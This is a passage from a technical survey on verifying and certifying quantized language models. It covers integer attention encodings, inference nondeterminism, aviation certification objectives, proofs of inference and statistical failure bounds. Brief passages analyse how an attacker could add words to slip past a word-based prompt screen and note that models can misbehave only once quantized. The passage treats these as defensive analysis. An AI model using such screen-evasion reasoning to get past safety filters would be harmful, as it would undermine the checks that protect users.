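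Other schemes also round the activations to 8 bits, so that the hardware can multiply integers. A few activations in language models are far larger than the rest, which makes a shared scale too coarse for the smaller ones. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) names LLM.int8 and SmoothQuant as methods for handling these outliers. LLM.int8 multiplies them separately in 16-bit floating point, while SmoothQuant shifts part of their size into the weights beforehand. Both methods normally keep softmax and normalization in floating point.

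Published accuracy figures may not come from integer arithmetic either. Researchers often simulate it by rounding the numbers, converting them back to floating point and multiplying the results. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) does this to avoid writing a separate integer program for every bit width. The simulation and the integer program start from the same rounded numbers but apply the scales at different stages, so the paper measures the simulation's error separately from the quantization error. A bit-precise proof about the simulation would not cover the integer program.

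Newer hardware supports floating-point numbers of 8 or even 4 bits, which share a scale within a small block:

| Format | Stored numbers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 8-bit floating point | A power of two for every 32 numbers |
| MXFP4 | 4-bit floating point | A power of two for every 32 numbers |
| NVFP4 | 4-bit floating point | An 8-bit floating-point number for every 16 numbers, and one 32-bit number for the whole matrix |

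Several open-weight models from 2025 came in low-precision formats. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 8-bit floating-point weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss models store most of their weights in MXFP4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking stores most of its weights as 4-bit integers.

Within a block, 4-bit floating point is close to integer arithmetic. Apart from the sign, an MXFP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The product of two such numbers is a multiple of 1/4 and at most 36, so a signed 14-bit integer can hold the sum of 32 products exactly. But different blocks have different scales, and the hardware adds their sums in floating point, which requires rounding. If only the weights are in MXFP4, as in gpt-oss, the products are ordinary floating-point products.

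The formats also keep changing. Converting quantized weights back to higher precision takes time, and *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026) proposes splitting each activation into low-precision parts to avoid this step. Each such design changes how the same weights are interpreted.

Exact verification is still possible in principle, since the NP-completeness result of Alsmann and colleagues for already quantized networks also covers floating-point formats. A verifier needs a full description of the hardware's rounding and order of summation, and a solver that can handle the resulting formula. Using an integer model instead would avoid both requirements.

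### Scales that depend on the input

The quantized classifiers in earlier sections have fixed scales. Activations in language models vary so much between tokens that many programs recompute the scale each time, usually by dividing the largest magnitude in a list of activations by 127.

Suppose a list contains 0.50, −0.20 and 1.27. The scale is 0.01, and the stored integers are 50, −20 and 127. If the third number rises to 3.81, the scale becomes 0.03 and the integers become 17, −7 and 127. The first two numbers have not changed, but their stored integers now represent 0.51 and −0.21. One outlier can therefore alter the rounding of every other number in the list.

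This step is also awkward to encode. If m is the largest magnitude in the list and q is the integer that stands for x, rounding to the nearest integer means that

(q − ½)m ≤ 127x ≤ (q + ½)m.

If the scale is fixed, m is a constant and the two inequalities are linear. If the scale is computed at run time, m is a variable, as q is, and the inequalities contain their product.

The cache can make the number format depend on the text. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) describes a cache that stores keys as 8-bit integers and values as 4-bit integers. It groups tokens into blocks of 16 and computes a block's scales when the block is full. Until then, the block stays in 16-bit floating point, so the precision of a token's key depends on how many tokens have followed it.

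Engineers can remove this obstacle by fixing the scales in advance, but this loses some accuracy. A compromise is to allow only powers of two, as the MX formats do. Each scale then has only a few possible values for a small set of inputs, and a verifier can check them one by one. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of blocks, so ten blocks with two possible scales each give 1,024 combinations.

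### Attention multiplies variables by each other

An ordinary layer multiplies activations by weights, which are constants during verification. Attention multiplies queries by keys, then multiplies the resulting attention weights by values, and all of these can depend on the input.

In an attention head of dimension 64, queries and keys have 64 components each, so scoring one pair of tokens takes 64 products. If the head reads 128 tokens, it scores 128 × 128 pairs, which takes 128 × 128 × 64 = 1,048,576 products. Models that generate text score each token only against itself and earlier tokens, which roughly halves the number. Averaging the values takes as many products again.

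No list of linear equations and inequalities can describe z = xy directly, because doubling both x and y quadruples z. An integer program can still express the product by splitting x into bits. If b is one bit and y lies between 0 and 255, these constraints make t equal to b times y:

t ≥ 0, t ≤ y, t ≤ 255b, t ≥ y − 255(1 − b).

An 8-bit x needs eight such groups, so the scores of one head take about 34 million inequalities. Some solvers accept products of variables directly but must search over them with loose linear bounds.

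In a bit-vector formula, multiplying by the constant 45 took three additions because the constant's bits determine which shifted copies of the input to add. If both factors are unknown, the circuit must combine every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes 64 "and" gates for two 8-bit numbers, or about 67 million for the scores of one attention head. Each product also needs up to 56 one-bit adders. At 14 clauses per adder and three per gate, the products alone need about a billion clauses, over fifty times as many as the first layer of the 8-bit MNIST classifier.

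Verification is difficult partly because of the model's size and partly because of multiplication. A solver may have to work backwards through a multiplier circuit, from a product to two numbers that give it. This is factoring, for which SAT solvers have no efficient method. A single 8-bit product is easy, since there are only 65,536 possible pairs of factors. In attention, however, each component of a query is multiplied by a component of each of up to 128 keys, so the solver cannot treat these products separately.

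The difficulty also depends on which parts of the input may vary. If an attacker can change only one token, the other tokens' queries and keys are constant in the first layer, so only 64 of the million products in the attention scores have two varying factors. From the second layer on, any token that can attend to the changed one may vary too, so most of the products can have two varying factors.

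*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives this observation a theoretical basis for a single attention head over the real numbers. If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary in boxes or ellipsoids, an algorithm can compute the head's worst-case output exactly in polynomial time. If the query also varies, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. Once the scores can change by a constant amount, even a good approximation is hard to compute. Ataei concludes that the difficulty comes from multiplying queries by keys, not from the softmax.

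### How real-valued verifiers bound these products

Existing transformer verifiers mostly use bound propagation over the real numbers instead of exact encodings. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present what they believe is the first such method. They bound each product xy from above and below by a linear function of x and y. For example, if x lies between 0 and 2 and y between 1 and 3, their upper bound is 3x.

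That bound can be far from the true product, but another linear function, x + 2y − 2, is also a valid upper bound:

| x | y | xy | 3x | x + 2y − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each bound is exact at a point where the other is off by 4. Using the smaller one at every point would be more precise, but the combined bound would not be linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially through the layers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use weighted averages of the two, which are linear and always valid. Their tool chooses the weights for each product by gradient-based optimization.

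The tool was tested on ten sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, in 1,400 tasks that each perturbed a single word. It did about as well as the method of Shi and colleagues on one-layer models, and proved robustness at radii up to 3.6 times as large on six-layer models. The advantage probably grows with depth because approximation error carries over from each layer to the next.

DeepT (Bonaert and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes instead of pairs of linear bounds. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), one verifier of this kind saves time by reducing the number of noise symbols and tightens its bounds by using the fact that attention weights add up to 1. The paper itself looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction, instead of a lower bound on its size. According to Ataei, mixed-integer programming can find exact worst cases for sparsemax, a piecewise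 linear substitute for softmax.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightens the bounds on softmax and so certifies more inputs, but leaves tight bounds for products to future work. Ataei bounds the softmax and the products together. Bounding each operation separately adds up their worst cases, even if no single input produces them all. On all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, his bounds were tighter than those of standard linear bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. He perturbed the inputs to individual heads, so the results don't extend to the whole model.

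All these methods could in principle account for rounding by widening their bounds at each step, as EQV does for feedforward networks, but the extra width would grow from layer to layer.

### Softmax, normalization and smooth activations

Softmax requires exponentials and a division, and normalization requires a square root. Many models also use smooth activation functions such as GELU. Mathematical libraries compute such functions with small errors that differ between platforms, so a bit-precise proof needs an exact model of the code that runs.

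Integer versions of these functions are easier to specify, for example with a lookup table. If an attention head has two scores, 2 and 1, the program subtracts the larger from both, which gives 0 and −1, and reads 255 and 94 from a table of exponentials scaled to 8 bits. These entries add up to 349, so the program multiplies each by 255/349 and rounds to get the attention weights 186 and 69, which stand for 0.729 and 0.271. A verifier can encode the table exactly, as ESBMC does for the sigmoid. The division is harder because the entries and their sum are both variables.

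I-BERT, an integer-only version of the language model RoBERTa, uses a quadratic polynomial instead. To compute e⁻¹, it splits −1 into −0.307 and −ln 2. The polynomial 0.3585(p + 1.353)² + 0.344 gives 0.736 at p = −0.307, and shifting this right by one bit halves it to 0.368, which matches the true value to three digits. Squaring p is another product of variables, so a table may be better for verification even if the polynomial is faster.

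Small changes in a program can still alter the function it computes. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) points out that a program which reads the scores only once must use the largest score so far as its reference, so it computes a different function from a program that first finds the overall maximum. The two would give the same result in exact arithmetic but may not with a coarse table.

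Researchers often simplify normalization to make verification easier. The standard transformers that Liu and colleagues tested leave out the division by the standard deviation, so their results don't cover the usual form of normalization. The constraint r² ≤ s < (r + 1)² describes the integer square root r of a sum s exactly, but it again contains products of variables.

Formal proofs about such components apply to the deployed code only to the extent that the code matches the model used in the proofs. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) includes proofs checked in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, but warns that this check does not establish that a deployed quantizer follows the paper's model. Establishing that is engineering work that someone has to do for every implementation.

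### The same prompt can give different results

A shared server runs a language model on requests from many users together, in a batch. The size of the batch can affect every user's results, so the model's output is not a function of the prompt alone. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this effect to the order in which the program adds numbers.

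When a GPU processes many requests together, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When there are few requests, some cores would be idle, so the program splits each sum into parts and distributes them among the cores. This changes the order of the additions, and floating-point rounding then changes the result. Every step is deterministic for a given batch, but users don't know or control which other requests are in it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same problem in SGLang, another program for serving language models.

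Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a model with 235 billion parameters, always choosing the token with the highest score. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed on the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", because a rounding error had reversed the order of two almost equal scores.

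The solution is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the program can always divide the work the same way. For attention, it can keep the size of the parts constant instead of their number, so that 1,000 cached tokens always form three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Text generation took about 60% longer with the fixed order in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the standard program. The developers had done little to optimize the new version. A different GPU or software version may still give different results, so a proof would apply to only one combination of hardware and software.

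Without such a fix, a proof has to cover every order of summation. Murray's certifier does this, but the method failed at 16-bit precision even for image classifiers. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem of summation order.

### Texts as inputs and outputs

Local robustness suits images because an image with slightly different brightness is still an image. A small change to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, usually gives a list that doesn't correspond to any token. Shi and colleagues nevertheless use regions around embeddings. A proof over such a region covers a replacement word only if the word's embedding lies inside it, and the proof must also rule out errors on countless points that no text can produce.

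The alternative is to list the permitted replacements. If each of 20 words in a prompt has five synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. Ataei shows that a program can efficiently find the exact worst case over such lists for a single head. But after the first layer, the possible values for different tokens depend on one another, so the result no longer applies directly.

Generation adds another difficulty because each chosen token becomes part of the next input. If a verifier can prove that every permitted prompt leads to the same first token, it can append that token and continue with the second. If two tokens are possible, it has to follow both. With two possibilities at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ texts to follow. If the program chooses tokens at random, the verifier must also treat the random numbers as inputs.

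The biggest obstacle may be defining the property to verify. Verification needs a precise condition on the outputs, such as "the model never ranks this token first." A faster solver would not make "the model never gives dangerous advice" precise. Developers could use a second network to classify the text, but the proof would then show only that this network classifies it as safe, and the verifier would have to analyze both networks.

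### The difference in size

The 6-bit MNIST classifier that Henzinger and colleagues verified has 52,650 parameters. A small language model with 7 billion parameters has about 130,000 times as many. Even VGGNet16, the largest real-valued network in VNN-COMP, has only about a fiftieth as many parameters as that language model.

The first layer of the 8-bit MNIST classifier took about 18 million clauses for 50,176 weights, or about 360 per weight. At the same rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 2.5 trillion clauses to process one token, not counting attention. Storing them would take tens of terabytes, and each additional token whose values can vary would add the same number of clauses.

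Transformer verifiers have worked on much smaller models. The most realistic model Liu and colleagues tested was TinyBERT, a compressed encoder with four layers. Judging by its layer sizes, those layers contain about 4.6 million weights, about 1/1,500 of the parameter count of the 7-billion-parameter model. TinyBERT classifies a text in a single pass, so the problem of generated tokens doesn't arise. The verification used real arithmetic and changed one word at a time.

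Faster GPUs and better bounds will probably raise these limits, as they have for image classifiers. But exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, and approximate bounds widen with every layer, so faster hardware alone is unlikely to close a gap of this size.

### Integer-only transformers as a target

Some transformers perform every operation in integer arithmetic, mainly to run on cheap hardware. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) covers two of them, I-BERT for text and I-ViT for images. *I-LLM* (2024) extends the approach to larger language models, with integer versions of matrix multiplication, softmax and normalization. It reports a negligible loss of accuracy with 4-bit weights and activations. The method still adapts its arithmetic at run time to the range of each token's values.

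Integer attention can also be fast, so developers may have a reason other than verification to adopt it. According to *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention*, a method called IntAttention runs up to 3.7 times faster than 16-bit floating-point attention on one Arm processor, and up to twice as fast as 8-bit attention with a floating-point softmax.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (Karim, 2026) describes the most fully specified example, a program that fixes the width of every integer, the rounding rule, and the tables for the exponential and GELU. A model with half a billion parameters produced identical output bits on an Arm and an x86 processor, and one with 106 billion parameters produced the same bits on three networked machines as on one. Karim works for the company that develops the program,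 and the results are the company's own.

This level of detail makes it clear which function to verify, but the design is not meant for compression or for solvers. The large model takes up 427 gigabytes because it uses four bytes per parameter, twice as many as with 16-bit numbers. Its weights have about 19 bits. If the numbers multiplied in attention are equally wide, each product takes 361 AND gates, compared with 64 for 8-bit numbers. The program also computes its activation scales at run time.

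Reproducible output lets anyone check a particular run by repeating it. *Seal, Then Sample* aims to prove that parts of a run were computed correctly without repeating the whole run. Neither check proves that a property holds for all prompts.

Calver's cache comes closer to verifying quantized attention. For each head and each generated token, the program computes a limit on how far rounding the keys and values can move the result from a 16-bit reference. If its checks detect a possible problem, it falls back to the 16-bit numbers, which it keeps in ordinary memory. Calver tested this on a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The limits hold only for inputs the program has processed, and Calver does not claim that together they guarantee the behavior of the whole model.

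None of these works proves a property of a quantized transformer's exact arithmetic over a set of inputs. A very small integer-only classifier would be a reasonable first target. With fixed scales, table-based functions and a fixed text length, it would avoid floating point, run-time scales and batch effects. One attention head of dimension 16 over 16 tokens needs 4,096 products for its scores and another 4,096 for its values. At 8 bits, these products take about 8 million clauses, fewer than the first layer of the MNIST classifier that bit-vector tools have verified. Because they multiply two variables, the search may still be much harder than one would expect from the clause count, and only an experiment could show by how much.

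## What can be certified about a compressed language model today?

Certification requires evidence about the model version that will be in service, which for a quantized network is the converted version. Aviation authorities have begun to set out what this evidence should contain.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, distinguishes between the trained model and the inference model, which is the version that runs on the target hardware. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, sets twelve objectives for turning one into the other and verifying the result. These matter most for quantization:

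| Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Set the tolerances for comparing the inference model's outputs with the trained model's |
| IMP-04 | Identify every change made after training, with the tools and hardware used, and validate its effect on behaviour and performance |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no change has adversely altered the model's defined properties |
| IMP-07 | Assess how differences between the training platform and the verification platform could affect the model |
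| IMP-08 to IMP-10 | Evaluate the inference model on the test data, and verify its stability and robustness |

The agency lists a switch to fixed-point arithmetic among the permitted optimizations, as long as it doesn't change the model's behaviour beyond the tolerances. Otherwise, the developer has to return to the learning stage and verify the change there. EASA expects IMP-06 to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. A quantization error bound below the tolerance would be suitable evidence for the inputs it covers. But according to the paper, formal methods for robustness currently appear to be limited to local evaluations. IMP-07 doesn't apply if the developer verifies all the model's properties on the target platform.

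None of this is binding yet. EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026. The agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that responses to public comments on them were still pending in September 2026.

SAE International and EUROCAE are also preparing a joint industry standard. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised learning, with no further learning after deployment, and excludes the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and as of August 2025 the committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by Valot, Fabre and colleagues, the draft standard and the concept paper both set high-level objectives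 to confirm that a model works as intended and keeps its training performance in the target environment.

Language models fall largely outside these plans for now. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* lists generative AI among the systems the agency will add later. The objectives are still a useful guide to what a developer should be able to show after compressing a language model.

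IMP-06 is the hardest to meet, because a formal proof needs a formula, and nobody can write "the model refuses harmful requests" as one. A formula could require the first token to be "Sorry" for every prompt on a list, but proving it would be weak evidence of safety, because a model can refuse in other words, or apologize and then comply.

### Lossless compression

Lossless compression supports the strongest claim about a compressed model without requiring a logical formula, because it stores the weights in fewer bits and restores them exactly before use. DFloat11, a format introduced in 2025, does this for weights in bfloat16, a floating-point format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits.

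The exponents in a trained language model cluster around a few values, so the format gives common exponents short codes. If only four exponents occurred, in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the weights, codes of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits would average 1.75 bits instead of 8. In real models the average is about 3 bits. The sign and fraction take another 8 bits, which gives the 11 in the format's name.

The GPU unpacks the weights shortly before multiplying them. If it then performs the same operations in the same order as it would for the original model, every output is identical bit for bit. The compressed model therefore keeps all of the original's properties, including its faults and any properties that nobody can write as a formula.

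Developers can check every weight by unpacking the compressed file and comparing it with the original. They need to check the calculation separately, because the program may use different multiplication routines. A server may also use the memory saved by compression to process more requests at once, which can change the order in which numbers are added.

The saving is modest. A model with 7 billion parameters shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 9.6, whereas 4-bit weights with one 16-bit scale per 128 weights would take about 3.6.

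### Small components within reach of a complete proof

A complete verifier can cover every input in a set, but only for components far smaller than a language model. One candidate is a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the model.

Many existing screening classifiers are too large for exact verification. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has about 22 million parameters, over 30 times as many as the largest network tested with EQV. It is also a transformer, and the multiplications in its attention layers make exact encodings large.

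A classifier that checks only which of 1,000 listed words occur in a prompt could be much smaller. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons and two outputs, it would have about 100,000 weights. QVIP and EQV have solved robustness problems for image classifiers with a hidden layer of the same size and about 80,000 weights. This design also avoids the problem with regions around embeddings, because adding a listed word changes one input from 0 to 1. Every permitted input therefore corresponds to a text that someone could write.

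A classifier with a single quantized neuron shows what such a proof would establish. Suppose it blocks every prompt with a score of at least 20, and an attacker adds harmless words to a prompt that scores 30 to get it through. If the most negative weights among the words not yet in the prompt are −4, −3, −2 and −2, three added words can lower the score only to 21, so the prompt stays blocked. Four can lower it to 19, which lets the prompt through. A network with a hidden layer would need a solver to find the worst combination.

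Ordinary software verification would then have to show that the surrounding program withholds blocked prompts from the language model. Together, the two proofs would guarantee that no prompt in the set reaches the model. They would not cover paraphrases that avoid the listed words, or the model's answers to prompts that pass the screen.

Restricting the output gives a similar guarantee. If the program lets the model choose only between the tokens "approve" and "reject", the answer will be one of the two whatever the weights are, though it may be the wrong one.

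### Tests that hold for the tested prompt

A language model of any size can be tested as a whole, but each test covers only one prompt. On an ordinary server, even the same prompt may not produce the same output twice, because other users' requests can affect it. EASA mentions a related difficulty with GPUs, which is that existing guidance on aviation hardware does not cover their non-deterministic pipelining.

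Deterministic inference removes this uncertainty for a given combination of hardware and software, if any random choices use a recorded seed. Running 10,000 tests then establishes 10,000 facts, which developers can recheck after each update. But changing one word gives an untested prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

The tests have to use the compressed model, because researchers have shown that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantized.

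### Proofs of which model ran

Someone who uses a language model over the internet can't tell whether the provider is running the version it tested. A cryptographic proof of inference lets them check. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that these weights produced that answer from the prompt. Checking the proof takes much less computation than running the model.

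Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and a checker can quickly test a claimed product C = AB by picking a random vector r and comparing Cr with A(Br). Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider claims that the product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the claim is false, and the last entry of the product should be 50.

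For two n × n matrices, this check takes about 3n² multiplications, whereas computing the product the usual way takes n³. The vector (1, 0) would have missed the error, but real systems draw the vector's entries from such a large range of numbers that missing an error is extremely unlikely. Rounding and softmax need another method. For example, the provider can prove that each input and its output appear together in a fixed table.

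These proofs work with integers, so the provider first has to convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, can prove a complete run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and the proof is under 200 kilobytes. Later systems are designed to require less computation, in some cases by proving only parts of a run.

Such a proof is bit-precise, but it covers a single run and shows only which quantized model produced the answer, so a harmful answer can still have a valid proof. The method is most useful alongside tests, because it prevents a provider from testing one version and serving another.

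### Bounds on the failure rate

Random testing can also support a claim about prompts that nobody has tested, as long as the claim is about an average. By the 3/n rule for sampling, 10,000 independent random prompts without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, the chance of finding no failure would be 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 5%. A few failures raise this limit but still leave a useful result:

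| Failures in 10,000 prompts | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.047% |
| 5 | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.170% |

At a million prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures a day. The limit on the failure rate comes from sampling, so it holds only if the prompts the model receives in use resemble the test prompts, and it doesn't cover prompts an attacker chooses.

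A person or program also has to decide which answers count as failures. If a program misses a fifth of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no recorded failures rises from 0.030% to about 0.037%.

Quantization also makes it easy to produce many versions of a model, so developers may test them all and mistakenly trust one because it passes. Suppose that 20 versions each fail on 0.03% of prompts. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 prompts without a failure, so if the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The chosen version therefore needs to be tested again on new prompts.

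Developers can also run the original and the compressed model on the same prompts and count how often their answers differ. If 10,000 prompts produce no difference, the compressed model's failure rate is at most about 0.03 percentage points above the original's, again with 95% confidence. A program can count differences without judging whether an answer is harmful. But a 4-bit model will often word a long answer differently, so the comparison works best for short answers, such as labels or multiple-choice answers.

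### SimCert: a proved share of inputs

SimCert calculates a limit on the difference between the two networks' outputs instead of estimating it from samples. Li and colleagues require the outputs to differ by at most ε on at least a proportion γ of the inputs in a region. They call γ a confidence level, but it is a proportion of inputs and doesn't depend on random sampling.

The tool analyzes both networks layer by layer, like the differential verifiers discussed earlier, and bounds the difference between their outputs above and below with linear functions of the input. If pruning has removed neurons from the compressed network, the tool replaces them with zeros so that the layers still match. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers and calculates how often either linear function can go beyond the permitted difference.

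PROVEN, an earlier tool for single networks, does the last step with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the random numbers. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses their variance. If a random quantity has variance σ² and is never more than M away from its mean, the probability that it exceeds the mean by at least t is at most

exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

In the paper's example, a single input x is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The difference between the two networks' outputs lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the permitted difference is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs stay within this limit, and Bernstein's guarantees at least 23.6%.

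Both figures are far lower than necessary. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only if x is less than −5/9, so the same two functions guarantee that at least 77.8% of inputs meet the requirement. This direct calculation is easy with one input variable but becomes harder with many.

Li and colleagues measure success by the certified radius, the largest distance from a sample at which the required share of inputs still passes. On two MNIST networks with layers of 1,024 neurons, they let 15 pixels vary and required 99.99% of inputs to pass. Using Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's increased the average radius from 0.021 to 0.032 for the three-layer network and from 0.012 to 0.017 for the four-layer one.

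They also pruned a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, or about 23 million weights, and let 30 pixels vary. For comparison, they used the verifier NeuroDiff to find the radius at which every input passes:

| Share pruned | Permitted difference | Radius for all inputs | Radius for 99.99%, Hoeffding | Radius for 99.99%, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
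| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Allowing one input in 10,000 to fail increased the radius by 9% to 20%, a small gain for giving up a guarantee that covers every input.

The published formula also doesn't explain this gain. It defines M as the largest deviation of the whole linear function from its mean. If t is smaller than M, the fraction t²/(2σ² + 2Mt/3) is below 1.5, so the formula's upper bound on the share of inputs that fail stays above 22%. If t is at least M, no input fails and no probability bound is needed. For a sum of independent terms, the inequality usually takes M from the largest single term, which can be much smaller. The researchers' program may use that version, but the paper doesn't say so.

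SimCert does not give bit-precise certificates for quantized networks, because it treats compression as a change to the weights and leaves out the rounding of activations. Li and colleagues report no bit width for any experiment. They cover only feedforward networks and leave transformers to future work.

### Proofs or tests?

The main reason to pursue proofs is that an attacker may find a failure that random tests miss, such as one that affects one prompt in a billion. Only a proof can rule out such a failure. For one-bit classifiers, changes to training made verification thousands of times faster. A transformer designed for verification, with integer arithmetic and fixed scales, might see a similar speedup. Regulators may also come to require such evidence, as EASA's expectations for IMP-06 suggest.

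A test runs the deployed program with all its actual rounding, while a proof applies to a mathematical description of the model. Number formats and GPU programs change so often that a proof could be out of date before anyone finished it. Tests also work when people can recognize a bad answer but cannot define one. EASA's objectives require developers to evaluate the inference model on the test data even if they have a complete proof about the trained model.

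At present, testing the deployed version of a whole language model is a better use of effort than attempting a proof, because most of the properties that matter have no formula and no solver could handle one for a model that large. Such testing includes deliberate attempts to make the model fail, since random prompts are weak evidence of how it will respond to an attacker. Proofs are realistic for small components with a precise task, such as the word-based screen, where an attacker would otherwise have time to search for a gap.
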